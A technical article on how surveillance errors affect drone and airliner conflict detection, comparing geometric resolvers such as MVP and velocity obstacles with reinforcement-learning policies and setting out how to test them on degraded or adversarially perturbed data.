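A 40-metre position error can hide a conflict between two drones, create a false one, or make almost no difference, depending on the error's direction relative to how the drones are moving past each other. The closest point of approach (CPA) calculation shows how, and an engineer can do it by hand. Geometric resolvers use the same calculation to choose their manoeuvres, which makes them a useful baseline. If a neural resolver loses separation on bad data, engineers can check whether a geometric one would have lost it too.

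### Distance and time at the closest point

The CPA formulas come from the squared distance between the two aircraft. With r and v again standing for relative position and velocity (intruder minus ownship), and neither aircraft manoeuvring, the squared distance after t seconds is

|r + vt|² = |r|² + 2t(r · v) + t²|v|².

The squared distance between the aircraft, |r + vt|², falls and then rises as t increases. It is smallest where its slope, 2(r · v) + 2t|v|², is zero, which gives t_CPA = −(r · v)/|v|². Substituting this time into r + vt gives the miss distance, d = |r + v t_CPA|.

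Relative to the ownship, the intruder moves along a straight line in the direction of v, and the miss distance is the shortest distance from the ownship to that line. A position error perpendicular to the line shifts the whole line, so the miss distance changes by the same amount. A position error along the line doesn't affect the miss distance, but it shifts the calculated time of closest approach by the error divided by the relative speed |v|.

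That division matters most when two aircraft fly at similar speeds on similar headings. Drones flying at 20 and 15 knots have a relative speed of 18 m/s if they meet head-on, but only 3 m/s if their headings differ by 10 degrees. A 17-metre error along the line shifts the predicted time by about one second in the first case and nearly six in the second.

A resolver usually acts on a conflict only if the loss of separation is predicted to start within a set look-ahead time. *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms* (Rahman, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra, 2025) gives this start time as t_CPA − √(R² − d²)/|v|, where t_CPA is the time of closest approach, R is the required separation, d is the miss distance and v is the relative velocity. The result is very sensitive to errors when d is only slightly less than R. With a 50-metre minimum and a relative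 speed of 3 m/s, increasing the miss distance from 0 to 3 metres delays the predicted start by 0.03 seconds, while increasing it from 45 to 48 metres delays it by 2.6 seconds.

### Combining the errors of two aircraft

The relative position r includes the position errors of both aircraft. If the errors are independent, their variances add, so the standard deviation of r on each axis is √(σ₁² + σ₂²). For two drones in the 30-metre accuracy class, each with a standard deviation of 12 metres, this is 17 metres.

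Errors that two aircraft share cancel out in their relative position. If both aircraft's errors have standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, the relative error has standard deviation σ√(2(1 − ρ)), which is zero when ρ = 1. The part of the Delft position offset common to all flights would therefore not affect a CPA calculation between two of them, but the offsets specific to each flight would. Shared errors still matter for buildings and boundaries, because a drone 20 metres from its reported position may be up to 20 metres closer to them than reported.

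The effect of a delay also depends on whether it shifts the relative position along the line of relative motion or across it. If every position in a ground system is *a* seconds old, the resolver has the relative position from *a* seconds ago, which in steady flight lies on the correct line. It therefore predicts the right miss distance but expects the closest approach *a* seconds too late. A resolver on board an aircraft has its own current position but an old one for the intruder. The error is then the distance the intruder has flown since that position, in the direction of the intruder's track, and part of it usually lies across the line. Mixing current and old positions can therefore distort the miss distance more than using positions that are all equally old.

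Velocity errors grow with time. If the relative velocity is wrong by δv, the predicted relative position after t seconds is wrong by t δv. For small errors, the standard deviation of the predicted miss distance is

σ_d = √(σ_r² + t²σ_v²),

where σ_r and σ_v are the relative position and velocity errors across the line, and t is the time to the closest approach.

### Drones with a 100-metre minimum

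Suppose two drones are flying at 20 m/s on tracks that cross at right angles. If the intruder's report is 2 seconds old, it places the intruder 40 metres behind its true position. The line of relative motion runs at 45 degrees to the intruder's track, so the error splits into 28 metres across the line and 28 metres along it. The predicted miss distance is therefore wrong by 28 metres, and the predicted time of closest approach is one second late.

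Whether an old position report hides a conflict depends on which drone reaches the crossing first. If the intruder arrives second, the old report makes it appear to arrive even later, so a true miss distance of 85 metres looks like 113 and the resolver would detect no conflict. If the intruder arrives first, a safe 113 metres looks like 85. When the same drones meet head-on, the whole 40-metre position error lies along the line of motion and does not change the miss distance.

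If each drone's velocity has an error with a standard deviation of 2 m/s on each axis, the error in their relative velocity is 2.8 m/s, which becomes 85 metres over 30 seconds. The figures in the table also include the 17-metre relative position error and are for drones on a collision course, with a true miss distance of zero. The last column gives the chance that a single calculation puts them more than 100 metres apart at their closest.

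| Time to closest approach | Error from velocity | Total error (σ) | Chance that a collision course looks safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 85 m | 87 m | 25% |
| 15 s | 42 m | 46 m | 3% |
| 10 s | 28 m | 33 m | 0.3% |
| 5 s | 14 m | 22 m | Under 0.01% |

In predictions more than about six seconds ahead, velocity errors matter more than position errors, so better satellite positioning alone would improve the 30-second prediction only slightly. Waiting makes the calculation much more reliable but the manoeuvre harder. A drone needs an average sideways speed of 6.7 m/s to move 100 metres sideways in 15 seconds, but 20 m/s, its full cruising speed, to do so in 5 seconds.

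### Airliners with a 5 NM minimum

At 450 knots, an airliner flies 1 NM in 8 seconds, the longest update interval that EUROCONTROL's 2012 specification allowed for 5 NM separation. If two such airliners cross at right angles and only the intruder's position is 8 seconds old, the calculated miss distance is wrong by 0.7 NM and the time of closest approach by 4 seconds. The intruder's 1 NM displacement is a fifth of the separation minimum, compared with two-fifths for the drone's 2-second-old report. If the drone's report were 8 seconds old, its position would be wrong by 160 metres, which is more than the drone's separation minimum.

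Position noise hardly matters for the airliners. Two aircraft that just meet the US position accuracy limit have a relative error of 54 metres on each axis, or 0.03 NM. Velocity errors matter more because conflicts between airliners are predicted further ahead. If the US velocity limit of 10 m/s is a 95 per cent radius, the relative velocity error is 5.8 m/s on each axis, which adds 0.9 NM of position error over five minutes. Direction errors can be worse. An airliner at 450 knots covers 37.5 NM in five minutes, so an error of one degree misplaces it by 0.65 NM. The European specification recommended a limit of 10 degrees in straight flight, and an error that large would misplace the airliner by 6.5 NM.

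### Bringing an old report up to date

The simplest way to correct for a report's age is to extrapolate, by multiplying the reported velocity by the age and adding the result to the reported position. In straight flight, this removes nearly all of the error, leaving only the velocity error multiplied by the age. For the drone, a 2 m/s velocity error leaves 4 metres of the original 40. For the airliner, a 10 m/s error leaves 80 metres of the original 1,852. If a message carries no usable time of measurement, however, the receiver cannot calculate how far to move the reported position.

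A turn causes errors in both the extrapolated position and the velocity. An airliner banked at 25 degrees at 450 knots changes heading by about 9 degrees in 8 seconds. A straight extrapolation over that time places it 146 metres from its true position, far less than the 1 NM it has flown. But the direction of the velocity is also wrong by 9 degrees. If the airliner then rolls level and flies straight for two minutes, the predicted position will be wrong by about 2.4 NM, nearly half the separation minimum.

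The same thing happens much faster with drones. A drone flying at 20 m/s and turning at 15 degrees per second changes heading by 30 degrees in 2 seconds. Extrapolating from a 2-second-old report misses its current position by only 10 metres, but projecting the old heading another 15 seconds adds about 155 metres of error. A tracking filter can detect a turn under way by combining several reports, which is one reason to use one, but it cannot determine from them when the turn will end or whether an aircraft now flying straight is about to turn.

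Guerreiro, Butler and colleagues, in *Conflict Detection Performance Analysis for Function Allocation Using Time-Shifted Recorded Traffic Data*, measured how much this matters for real flight paths. They took one day of US traffic from March 2013, cleaned the recordings, and kept 30,779 flight tracks above 18,000 feet. They then shifted each flight's start by up to an hour earlier or later, which brought together aircraft that had not flown near each other and produced 15,574 losses of separation under a 5 NM, 800-foot minimum. Every 60 seconds, a program projected each aircraft in a straight line for 20 minutes and listed the conflicts it found. A prediction counted as correct only if its time and place roughly matched a loss of separation in the shifted traffic.

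Even with error-free data, 74 per cent of alerts were false at a look-ahead time of 20 minutes. Shortening the look-ahead to five minutes cut this to 48 per cent, and one minute cut it to 15 per cent. The main cause of the false alerts was aircraft turning, climbing or levelling off in ways a straight-line projection does not predict. The researchers then added one surveillance error at a time to the 20-minute case.

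| Error added | False alerts | Losses of separation never predicted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4% | 6.3% |
| 15 s uncorrected lag, all aircraft | 76.4% | 12.2% |
| Horizontal position, σ = 0.25 NM | 74.8% | 7.3% |
| Speed, σ = 20 knots | 78.6% | 7.2% |
| Direction, σ = 1° | 74.9% | 6.3% |
| Vertical speed, σ = 200 ft/min | 88.3% | 5.6% |

Lag nearly doubled the number of losses that the program never predicted. The smaller differences in that column are harder to interpret, because changing only the random time shifts moved the figure between 5.7 and 7.0 per cent. The lag was the same for all aircraft, so it would not have affected the miss distances calculated for straight flight. The extra failures probably came from aircraft that manoeuvred shortly before losing separation, when a 15-second delay used up much of the remaining warning time. Errors in vertical speed had by far the largest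 effect on false alerts. An error of 200 feet per minute adds up to 1,000 feet in five minutes, enough to make an aircraft in level flight appear to climb into traffic at the next level.

### How geometric resolvers choose a manoeuvre

The Modified Voltage Potential (MVP) method grew out of the idea of treating aircraft as electrically charged particles that repel one another. It first calculates where both aircraft will be at their closest approach. It then pushes the ownship directly away from the intruder's predicted position, by just enough to reach the required separation in the time left. The size of the velocity change is

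(R/ε − d)/t_CPA, with ε = cos(arcsin(R/|r|) − arcsin(d/|r|)).

Without ε, the formula is the extra separation needed divided by the time available. ε corrects for the manoeuvre's effect on the time of closest approach. Without this correction, the ownship would still pass slightly inside the minimum. For the crossing drones, with 15 seconds left, a 20-metre miss distance and a 100-metre minimum, the formula gives a change of 5.46 m/s.

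The velocity-obstacle method finds all ownship velocities that would lead to a loss of separation. It starts with a circle of radius R around the intruder and the cone formed by the two lines from the ownship that are tangent to the circle. Any relative velocity that points inside this cone leads into the circle. Adding the intruder's velocity to the cone gives the ownship velocities to avoid, and the method picks the velocity on the edge of that region closest to the current one. For the same two drones, the smallest change is 5.36 m/s.

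The velocity-obstacle and MVP methods give almost the same answer here because both choose a velocity on the same edge of the velocity obstacle. The velocity-obstacle method makes the shortest change, which is perpendicular to that edge. The MVP change is perpendicular to the relative velocity, so it is slightly larger. A priority-based variant of the velocity-obstacle method adds right-of-way rules, so only the aircraft that lacks priority manoeuvres.

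Both methods aim for exactly the required separation, which leaves no room for error. If only one aircraft manoeuvred, and only once, on data with symmetrical errors, it would end up inside the minimum about half the time. In practice both aircraft normally make the full change, which gives roughly twice the movement needed, and they repeat the calculation as new reports arrive. An engineer can also set R above the legal minimum. For the drones at 15 seconds, where the miss distance has a standard deviation of 46 metres, adding 1.645 standard deviations would raise R from 100 to 175 metres. A pair that will truly miss by 100 metres would then trigger a manoeuvre 95 per cent of the time, but many pairs that were never in danger would also trigger one.

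The calculation is most likely to choose the wrong direction for the avoidance manoeuvre when the aircraft are closest to a collision course. If the intruder will pass 5 metres to the left and the relative position error across the line is 17 metres, the calculation will put it on the right 39 per cent of the time. One wrong choice is not very dangerous, because with such a small miss distance an escape to either side takes nearly the same effort. Reversals are a bigger problem, because if the next report puts the intruder on the other side, the second manoeuvre undoes the first. If one aircraft has missed a report, the two can also calculate incompatible manoeuvres, and both may then turn the same way.

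### Airliners under simulated ADS-B limits

For airliners, the direct evidence on MVP is reassuring but has some gaps. In *Effect of ADS-B Characteristics on Airborne Conflict Detection and Resolution*, Langejan, Sunil and colleagues (2016) simulated 50, 75 or 100 aircraft at a time in BlueSky, with a separation minimum of 5 NM or 1,000 feet and a five-minute look-ahead. They compared perfect data with two ADS-B models. The "realistic" model was based on published measurements and had a 30-metre standard deviation in position and no velocity error. The other represented equipment at the minimum performance standard, with standard deviations of 50 metres in position, 10 m/s in speed and 3 degrees in heading. Both models also lost messages, more often at long range and in heavy traffic.

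Under the minimum standard, 11 per cent of detected conflicts were false and the resolver missed about 5 per cent of real ones. Under the realistic model, these figures were 6 and 4 per cent. But the number of losses of separation per aircraft did not differ significantly from the number with perfect data.

That result is plausible even though an error of 3 degrees misplaces an airliner by about 2 NM over five minutes. A five-minute look-ahead leaves time for many more reports, and the velocity error matters less as the closest approach gets nearer. The study ran only five simulations per setting, however, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. Langejan and colleagues also assumed a latency of only 20 milliseconds, about a tenth of the typical delay in the Delft recordings, so they barely tested the effect of old reports.

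Reception range had a much larger effect because it limits warning time. Cutting the range from 96 NM to 24 NM increased losses of separation by about 50 per cent. At 12 NM, they rose by 250 per cent in the densest traffic. Two airliners meeting head-on at 450 knots each close at 900 knots, so a 12 NM range gives 48 seconds of warning and a 24 NM range gives 96 seconds. A five-minute look-ahead needs 75 NM. The paper calls the method "very robust" even at a quarter of the standard range (24 NM), which is generous given the 50 per cent increase in losses of separation.

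A further increase in range, from 96 to 192 NM, made the results slightly worse because each aircraft then received more transmissions that could overlap. In the study's model, a message gets through only if no other message overlaps it. Each aircraft sends 6.4 messages a second, each lasting 120 microseconds, so the chance that a message gets through with N aircraft in range is exp(−0.00077N). For 100 aircraft this is 93 per cent, before counting collision avoidance signals on the same frequency.

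### Drones under position errors and late reports

In a 2024 study of position error alone, Rahman and colleagues tested MVP and both velocity-obstacle variants on pairs of drones, with 50-metre separation and a 15-second look-ahead. The ownship flew at 20 knots. The intruder flew at 5, 15, 25 or 35 knots and approached from every heading in one-degree steps, with 500 runs for each case. Their main measure, the intrusion prevention rate, is the share of conflicts that did not become losses of separation.

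| Method | Mean prevention rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| MVP | 0.985 | 0.009 |
| Velocity obstacle, smallest change | 0.983 | 0.024 |
| Velocity obstacle, priority-based | 0.960 | 0.036 |

The first two averages are nearly the same, but the smallest-change method prevented only 94 per cent of losses of separation against a 15-knot intruder on a heading within 45 degrees of the ownship's. The priority-based variant prevented 98 per cent in that case, but only 92 per cent at angles of 90 to 135 degrees, where the smallest-change method prevented practically all of them. Most losses of separation were shallow. The mean closest distance for MVP was 44 metres, which must refer only to encounters that lost separation, since 98.5 per cent of conflicts stayed outside 50 metres.

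Rahman and colleagues tested whether MVP did better only because it makes slightly larger velocity changes. They enlarged the velocity-obstacle changes by scaling the ownship's speed in the calculation by 10 and 15 per cent, and the prevention rate fell both times. In their 2025 paper, they argue that MVP does better because it keeps pushing outward, which avoids reversals.

Relative speed may be part of the reason. In the earlier example, the drones fly at 20 and 15 knots with headings 10 degrees apart, on a collision course and 15 seconds from losing separation. If only the ownship acts, the velocity-obstacle change reduces their relative speed from 3.0 to 2.6 m/s, while the MVP change raises it to 3.5 m/s. At a lower relative speed, the same error changes the direction of relative motion more, so the next calculation is less stable.

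The 2024 paper specifies the 30-metre accuracy class and a Gaussian distribution, but doesn't give the standard deviation. The 2025 paper incorrectly converts a 95 per cent radius of 30 metres into a standard deviation of 6.127 metres on each axis, when the correct figure is 12.26. With 6.127 metres, 95 per cent of positions fall within 15 metres of the true position. The paper also converts a 1 m/s velocity bound into 0.204 m/s instead of 0.408. In both cases the correct value appears to have been halved. The journal version, published under the same title (Rahman, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra, 2026), still uses 6.127 metres.

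If the 2024 study used the same conversion, its prevention rates apply to drones with 15-metre accuracy, and drones with 30-metre accuracy would probably have lower rates. The comparison between methods is less affected, because all were tested with the same errors. Anyone using 0.985 as a benchmark for a neural resolver should first rerun MVP with a stated standard deviation.

The other 2024 study combined position errors with late reports and tested only MVP. Rahman and colleagues varied the look-ahead time from 6 to 100 seconds and used separation distances of 30 and 50 metres. When data arrived every 0.05 seconds, MVP prevented nearly all losses of separation except at the 6-second look-ahead. One-second updates lowered the prevention rate, and late reception lowered it further. Raising the look-ahead from 6 to 15 seconds increased the rate a great deal, but raising it to 50 or 100 seconds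 added little. With a look-ahead of 15 seconds or more, the median prevention rate stayed above 90 per cent even in the 30-metre accuracy class.

Raising the minimum separation distance lowered the prevention rate, because drones that pass 40 metres apart count as a success under a 30-metre minimum but a failure under a 50-metre one. The larger minimum was still safer. In the worst cases, drones trying to stay 50 metres apart came within about 25 metres of each other, while those trying to stay 30 metres apart could collide. The prevention rate can therefore be misleading when the minimum changes, and a fair comparison between resolvers should also include the closest distances.

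These methods tolerate position and timing errors in large part because reports are repeated. Rahman and colleagues found that a single calculation detects a conflict less than half the time when the loss of separation is exactly one look-ahead time away. In about half of cases, errors make the loss appear to fall beyond the look-ahead time, and sometimes they also make the miss distance look safe. But each new report gives the resolver another chance to detect the conflict. If detection has probability p_t at each step, the chance of missing every time is the product of all the (1 − p_t) terms. Five attempts at 50 per cent each would leave a 3 per cent chance of missing the conflict.

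That multiplication is valid only if the errors are independent. If an intruder's position has a constant bias, all five reports are wrong in the same way, and the chance of missing the conflict may stay close to 50 per cent. Simulations that draw a new Gaussian error for every report can therefore make geometric resolvers look safer than they would be with the persistent errors of real equipment.

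### Why a neural resolver can respond differently

The equations above describe how an error affects the geometry, but they do not determine how it affects a neural resolver's choice, because the resolver has no step that calculates a closest approach.

A neural network can be less sensitive to small position errors than the Modified Voltage Potential (MVP) method. MVP divides by the miss distance to find the direction of its push and by the time remaining to find the size, so small errors can cause large changes when either number is close to zero. A network has no such division built in. It may also have learned to act early and leave more room than the minimum, if that earned higher rewards in training. And a policy that can only slow down, hold speed or speed up will give the same answer for a wide range of observations, so a 40-metre error often doesn't change its choice. *Deep Reinforcement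 Learning for Drone Conflict Resolution Under Uncertainty* (Vlaskin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reports fewer losses of separation with a learned policy than with MVP in drone simulations with Gaussian position noise.

Small position errors matter most near the boundary between two actions. Suppose a policy always takes the most probable action and gives "slow down" a probability of 0.51 and "speed up" 0.49. An error of a few metres may reverse the order. The aircraft then does the opposite, although the probabilities have barely changed, and with a 12-second decision cycle it continues until the next decision. If the next report moves the observation back across the boundary, the aircraft switches back. Choosing actions at random according to their probabilities removes the sharp boundary, but the aircraft may then act differently even when the observation stays the same.

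Geometric resolvers also have switching points, such as the one between left and right, but an engineer can find them from the formula. In a network, the switching points depend on thousands of trained parameters and may lie in places with no obvious geometric meaning, so finding them takes testing.

Errors that cancel in a CPA calculation may still affect a network's output. A position bias shared by every aircraft leaves their relative positions unchanged, but it alters the horizontal positions that the drone policy of Zongo and colleagues receives and the distances to route crossings that the A320 policy receives.

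Like a formula, a network that uses only the latest observation must respond in the same way to a collision course and a safe 100-metre miss if both produce the same observation. It could learn to be cautious in both cases, but only if its training included both. When a policy is trained on error-free data, every aircraft that appears to be on course to miss by 100 metres really is, so nothing in the training teaches the policy to be cautious.

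## Testing a trained resolver on degraded data

The most direct way to test how a neural resolver handles bad data is to run it in a simulator on exact observations, then on observations with known errors, and compare how well it keeps aircraft apart. Published tests roughly follow this plan, but they differ in ways that make their results hard to compare, and some omit the runs needed to judge whether a result is good or bad.

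### Same policy, same traffic, different data

The tester first freezes the policy's parameters. If the network kept learning during the test, it could adapt to the data errors, and the result would partly measure retraining. If the policy samples its actions at random, the tester should either have it take the most probable action every time or reuse the same random numbers in every run.

Each traffic scenario, with its entry times, routes, speeds and wind, then runs once with clean data and once with degraded data. The two runs diverge once the policy chooses a different action, but they start from the same situation, so heavier traffic cannot explain a difference between them. Traffic can easily affect the results more than data quality does. In *Lateral and Vertical Air Traffic Control Under Uncertainty Using Reinforcement Learning*, Badea, Groot and colleagues trained a policy to separate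 10 simulated airliners and then tested it with 20. Losses of separation under a 5 NM minimum rose from 0.52 to 7.22 per episode, although the data were perfect in both cases.

The errors should affect only the policy's inputs. The scoring program should measure distances between the aircraft's true positions, because a 30-metre error in the reported positions could make a safe pass at 120 metres look like an NMAC, or hide a real one.

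Testing one error type at a time shows which errors degrade performance, and testing combinations shows whether they make each other worse. *RVC-NMPC* (2025) tests a grid of message delays and message rates on a drone controller that plans its path by repeated optimisation rather than with a trained policy. Delays ranged up to 400 milliseconds and rates down to 2 messages a second, with 100 four-drone flights for each pair of values. The controller tolerated delays of up to 50 milliseconds and rates down to 10 messages a second. Limits like these are more useful than a single pass or fail because an engineer can compare them with the specification for a real data link.

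Needless manoeuvres and delays are worth counting as well as losses of separation, because a resolver that reacts to noise by slowing every aircraft may keep them apart but cause long delays. A program can count a manoeuvre as needless if the aircraft's true positions and velocities show no conflict within the look-ahead time. It can measure delay by comparing each flight's duration with the time the same flight takes when no aircraft manoeuvres. In the air-taxi study, Brittain and colleagues found that most of their policy's actions were to hold speed or altitude. However, they gave a single distribution of actions for the whole evaluation, which doesn't show whether noisy data caused extra manoeuvres.

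Tests should also run a geometric resolver, such as MVP, on the same scenarios with the same degraded data. Both resolvers should have the same actions available, so if the learned policy can only change speed, MVP should only change speed too. The 2025 drone study by Vlaskin and colleagues included a comparison with MVP, but most tests of learned policies lack one.

The tester also needs a run in which no aircraft manoeuvres, to show how many NMACs would occur without the resolver. Ten NMACs with the resolver is a large improvement if there would have been 200 without it, but a worse result than having no resolver if there would have been eight. Brittain and colleagues express the comparison as a risk ratio, the probability of an NMAC with the resolver divided by the probability without it. A ratio near 0 means that the resolver prevents nearly all NMACs, 1 means that it makes no difference,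 and anything above 1 means that it causes more than it prevents.

Tests of a policy trained on data with errors should include kinds of error that were absent from its training. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (Panda, Perrusquía and Guo, 2025) tested policies for a single drone avoiding moving obstacles while spoofed satellite signals falsified its data. None of the policies had trained on this attack. Under a fixed spoofing attack, the best of the standard robust methods completed only 20 to 24 per cent of its missions, fewer than an ordinary policy with no robust training.

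### How many runs a test needs

Suppose a resolver gets through 100 independent episodes without an NMAC. If the true chance of an NMAC in an episode is p, the chance of seeing none in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

For 100 episodes without an NMAC, the bound is 0.03. A resolver that has an NMAC in about 3% of episodes would still have none in one of every twenty 100-episode tests. The bound is about 0.1 after 30 episodes without an NMAC and 0.003 after 1,000.

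Aviation safety targets are far stricter than this. For collisions between airliners en route, the usual target of the International Civil Aviation Organization is at most 5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour in each dimension (vertical, for example). That target does not apply directly to package drones, which carry nobody, but it gives a sense of scale. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) simulates about 65 drones per episode on routes of about 10 km. At 20 m/s each flight lasts just over eight minutes, so an episode contains about 9 flight hours, and 100 episodes about 900. With no NMAC in 900 hours, the upper bound on the NMAC rate is one per 300 flight hours. Even if only one NMAC in 1,000 became a collision, that bound would allow almost 700 times as many collisions as the airliner target allows fatal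 accidents.

Demonstrating 5 × 10⁻⁹ directly would take 600 million flight hours without a collision, or 67 million such episodes. Nobody tests a resolver that way, so a safety case breaks the risk into parts, such as how often conflicts arise, how often the resolver fails to remove one, and how often the collision avoidance system then fails too. Simulations can concentrate on dangerous encounters if the analysis corrects for how rare they are in real traffic. Brittain and colleagues also recommend adaptive stress testing, in which a program searches for likely sequences of events that end in failure.

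Comparing clean with degraded data takes fewer runs, because the question is only whether the rate has changed. If NMACs occur independently, at average rates of λ₁ and λ₂ per episode, the number of episodes needed with each kind of data is roughly

n = 7.8 (λ₁ + λ₂)/(λ₁ − λ₂)².

The constant 7.8 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Detecting a rise from 0.02 to 0.20 NMACs per episode takes about 50 episodes. A rise from 0.20 to 0.30 takes about 400, and a rise from 0.02 to 0.04 takes nearly 1,200. Tests in this field customarily use 100 episodes, which is enough to detect a collapse in performance but usually too few to detect a doubling of a small rate.

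All these figures assume independent episodes. Brittain and colleagues evaluated their air-taxi policy on 100 three-hour windows drawn at random from a day of simulated traffic. If all 100 came from the same day, they overlap heavily, because a day holds only eight non-overlapping three-hour windows. The 65 drones in one episode are not independent tests either, because one drone's late braking can affect the drones behind it.

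Running more episodes on one network also cannot show how much the result depends on that network. Training starts from random parameters, and two networks with the same design and the same score on clean data may react differently to errors. A thorough test would therefore be repeated on several separately trained networks.

### Air taxis in noisy and missing traffic data

The clearest test of position noise alone concerns air taxis approaching a vertiport, a landing site for aircraft that take off vertically. Waltz, Okhrin and Schultz (2024), in *Self-organized free-flight arrival for urban air mobility*, simulated up to 30 arrivals per run in BlueSky, using the flight characteristics of a small DJI drone. The aircraft stay within 800 metres of the vertiport, all at the same altitude, until their turn to land. They cannot hover or change speed, and can only change heading by up to 5 degrees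 once a second. The study defines an "incident" as two aircraft coming within 100 metres of each other, and an "accident" as two coming within 10 metres.

The trained policy sends the aircraft round the vertiport in one direction, although nobody programmed it to. With exact data, accidents occurred in 8 of 180 runs, all with 20 or more aircraft. Most incidents came from aircraft entering the airspace close to others. The accidents stopped when Waltz and colleagues kept each entry gate closed while another aircraft was within 300 metres of it.

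With the gate rule in place, the researchers added Gaussian noise to every aircraft's position, drawing a new error each second. They ran 30 simulations at each traffic level. The noise standard deviations apply to each horizontal axis.

| Standard deviation | 95% radius | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 24 m | Flight stays smooth; safety stays high |
| 20 m | 49 m | Flight stays smooth; safety stays high |
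| 100 m | 245 m | More incidents; some accidents |

The policy was almost certainly trained without position noise, although Waltz and colleagues never say so outright. They describe randomizing the entry angles, headings, speeds and number of aircraft during training, but they mention no errors in the reported positions until they test the finished policy.

The researchers credit the good results at 10 and 20 metres mainly to the network's memory. It receives the current observation and the two before it, so it can partly average out errors that change every second. This explanation is reasonable, but they did not test a version without memory. The traffic pattern may matter just as much. In a separate demonstration with 12 aircraft and exact data, none came within 300 metres of another, which leaves 200 metres to spare. Averaging would not reduce a constant bias, which the study did not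 test.

The same policy then flew five palm-sized drones in a laboratory, which shows that it can control real aircraft. A camera-based motion capture system supplied the positions, so the flights did not test the policy on degraded surveillance data.

Brittain and colleagues tested how noise affects air taxis in corridors over New York. The horizontal position noise has a standard deviation of 0.0001 in latitude and longitude, presumably in degrees, which is about 11 metres north–south and 8 metres east–west. That is small compared with their horizontal NMAC limit of 500 feet (152 metres). The altitude noise has a standard deviation of 100 feet, which equals the vertical limit. If each aircraft's altitude has an independent error of that size, two aircraft at the same height will appear more than 100 feet apart about half the time.

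Even so, the policy kept its risk ratio well below 1, and it did better with noisy data than an older learned policy did with perfect data. This is encouraging, but comparing two learned policies does not show how well a geometric resolver would have performed.

The same study also tested missing data by giving some aircraft no traffic information for their entire flight, although others could still observe them. The risk ratio rose with the share of such aircraft, and it rose more for the older policy. A loss that lasts a whole flight resembles a failed receiver, so the test reveals little about gaps of a few seconds, when a resolver may lose data on an intruder in the middle of a manoeuvre.

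### Two drone studies on one test bed

Two 2026 studies from George Washington University provide the most detailed figures on how policies trained on clean data fail. Zongo and colleagues, including co-authors from the University of Texas at Austin, published the first in March, and Zongo and Wei published the second in July. Both use BlueSky and the same layout, in which two routes of about 10 km cross at one waypoint and merge at a later one.

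The simulated aircraft is Amazon's MK30 delivery drone, which cruises at 20 m/s and can fly at 7.5 to 36 m/s. In the March study, drones enter each route at random times, at least 30 seconds apart. Every second, each drone can hold its speed or change it by 2.57 m/s in either direction. It cannot turn off its route or change altitude, so it can avoid another drone only by reaching the crossing or the merge at a different time. The NMAC distance is 100 metres, and each setting runs for 100 episodes.

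Both studies trained a policy with PPO on exact observations, then tested it against an adversary, a program that chooses harmful errors. The adversary can shift each horizontal coordinate by up to 60 metres and each speed by up to 2 m/s. The 60-metre limit reflects errors that researchers have measured among tall buildings, where satellite signals bounce off walls. The limit applies to each axis separately, so a drone's position can be wrong by up to 85 metres diagonally, and the relative position of two drones by up to 170 metres.

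With exact data, both policies had almost no near mid-air collisions (NMACs). In the March study, the policy trained on clean data still had close to zero at corruption probabilities up to about 0.25. Above that, NMACs rose steeply, reaching about 18 per episode at 0.95. The table gives the July rates as Zongo and Wei report them and adds 95 per cent intervals, which assume that NMACs occur independently.

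| Degradation intensity | Largest shift on each axis | NMACs per episode | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 m | 0.02 | 0.002–0.07 |
| 0.25 | 15 m | 0.19 | 0.11–0.30 |
| 0.35 | 21 m | 0.19 | 0.11–0.30 |
| 0.50 | 30 m | 0.31 | 0.21–0.44 |
| 0.75 | 45 m | 0.23 | 0.15–0.35 |
| 1.00 | 60 m | 0.67 | 0.52–0.85 |

The first step, a shift of at most 15 metres on each axis, raised the NMAC rate about tenfold. Errors of that size are ordinary for satellite navigation in a city, but they do not always point in the most harmful direction, so random noise of the same size would probably raise the rate less. The dip at 0.75 could easily be due to chance, and the rates from 0.25 to 0.75 are too close together to show a trend.

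### Why 18 in one study and 0.67 in the other

The two highest figures differ by a factor of about 27, for policies with the same training method on the same routes. R is measured on different scales, but this does not explain the gap. In March, R is the chance that a false observation replaces the true one at a given second, while in July it is how far every observation is moved towards a false one, as a fraction of the distance between them.

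| | March 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of R | Corruption probability | Degradation intensity |
| Shift near the top of the scale | Full size at 95% of steps, none at 5% | Full size at every step |
| What the adversary does | Makes the situation look as bad as possible to the critic | Makes the traffic look safer than it is |
| Heading error | 5 degrees | None |
| Choice of direction | Recalculated every second from the network | Follows from the positions and speeds |

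The size and frequency of the shifts do not explain the difference in performance. The July adversary applies full-size position shifts slightly more often, which by itself should have made its policy perform worse.

The studies do differ in what the adversary tries to achieve. The March adversary uses the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward. For every number in the observation, it checks whether a small increase would raise or lower the critic's estimate, and then shifts the number by the full allowed amount in the direction that lowers it. As a formula, the false observation is

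S − κ · sign(∇V(S)),

where S is the true state, κ is the largest allowed shift, and ∇V(S) is the rate at which the critic's estimate V changes with each number. The July adversary instead inflates the distances between drones and makes them appear to close more slowly, or to fly apart.

So the March policy responds to false alarms, while the July policy misses real threats. The March policy had worse results, although one would expect missed threats to do more harm. False alarms alone are also a weak explanation for 18 NMACs, because a runtime filter in the July study deliberately gave the policy input that placed traffic closer than reported, and this mostly reduced NMACs.

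A better explanation is that the March adversary calculates its errors from the network under attack. The actor and the critic share their first layers, so an error that distorts the critic's estimate is likely to distort the choice of action too. The adversary can also produce combinations that never occur in real traffic, such as a drone beside its route with a heading that doesn't match it, and a policy trained on clean data has not been trained on these. The July adversary uses only the geometry of the traffic, so it does not target weak points in the network.

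Heading errors may add to this effect. A 5-degree error changes a drone's apparent sideways speed by only 1.7 m/s, which isn't very harmful in itself. But drones on fixed routes fly only a few headings, and a network trained only on those could respond unpredictably to a small deviation. Zongo and Wei assume exact headings because drones measure them with magnetometers and inertial sensors. They warn that an attacker who could falsify headings might make a head-on encounter look like a crossing, though that would take an error much larger than 5 degrees.

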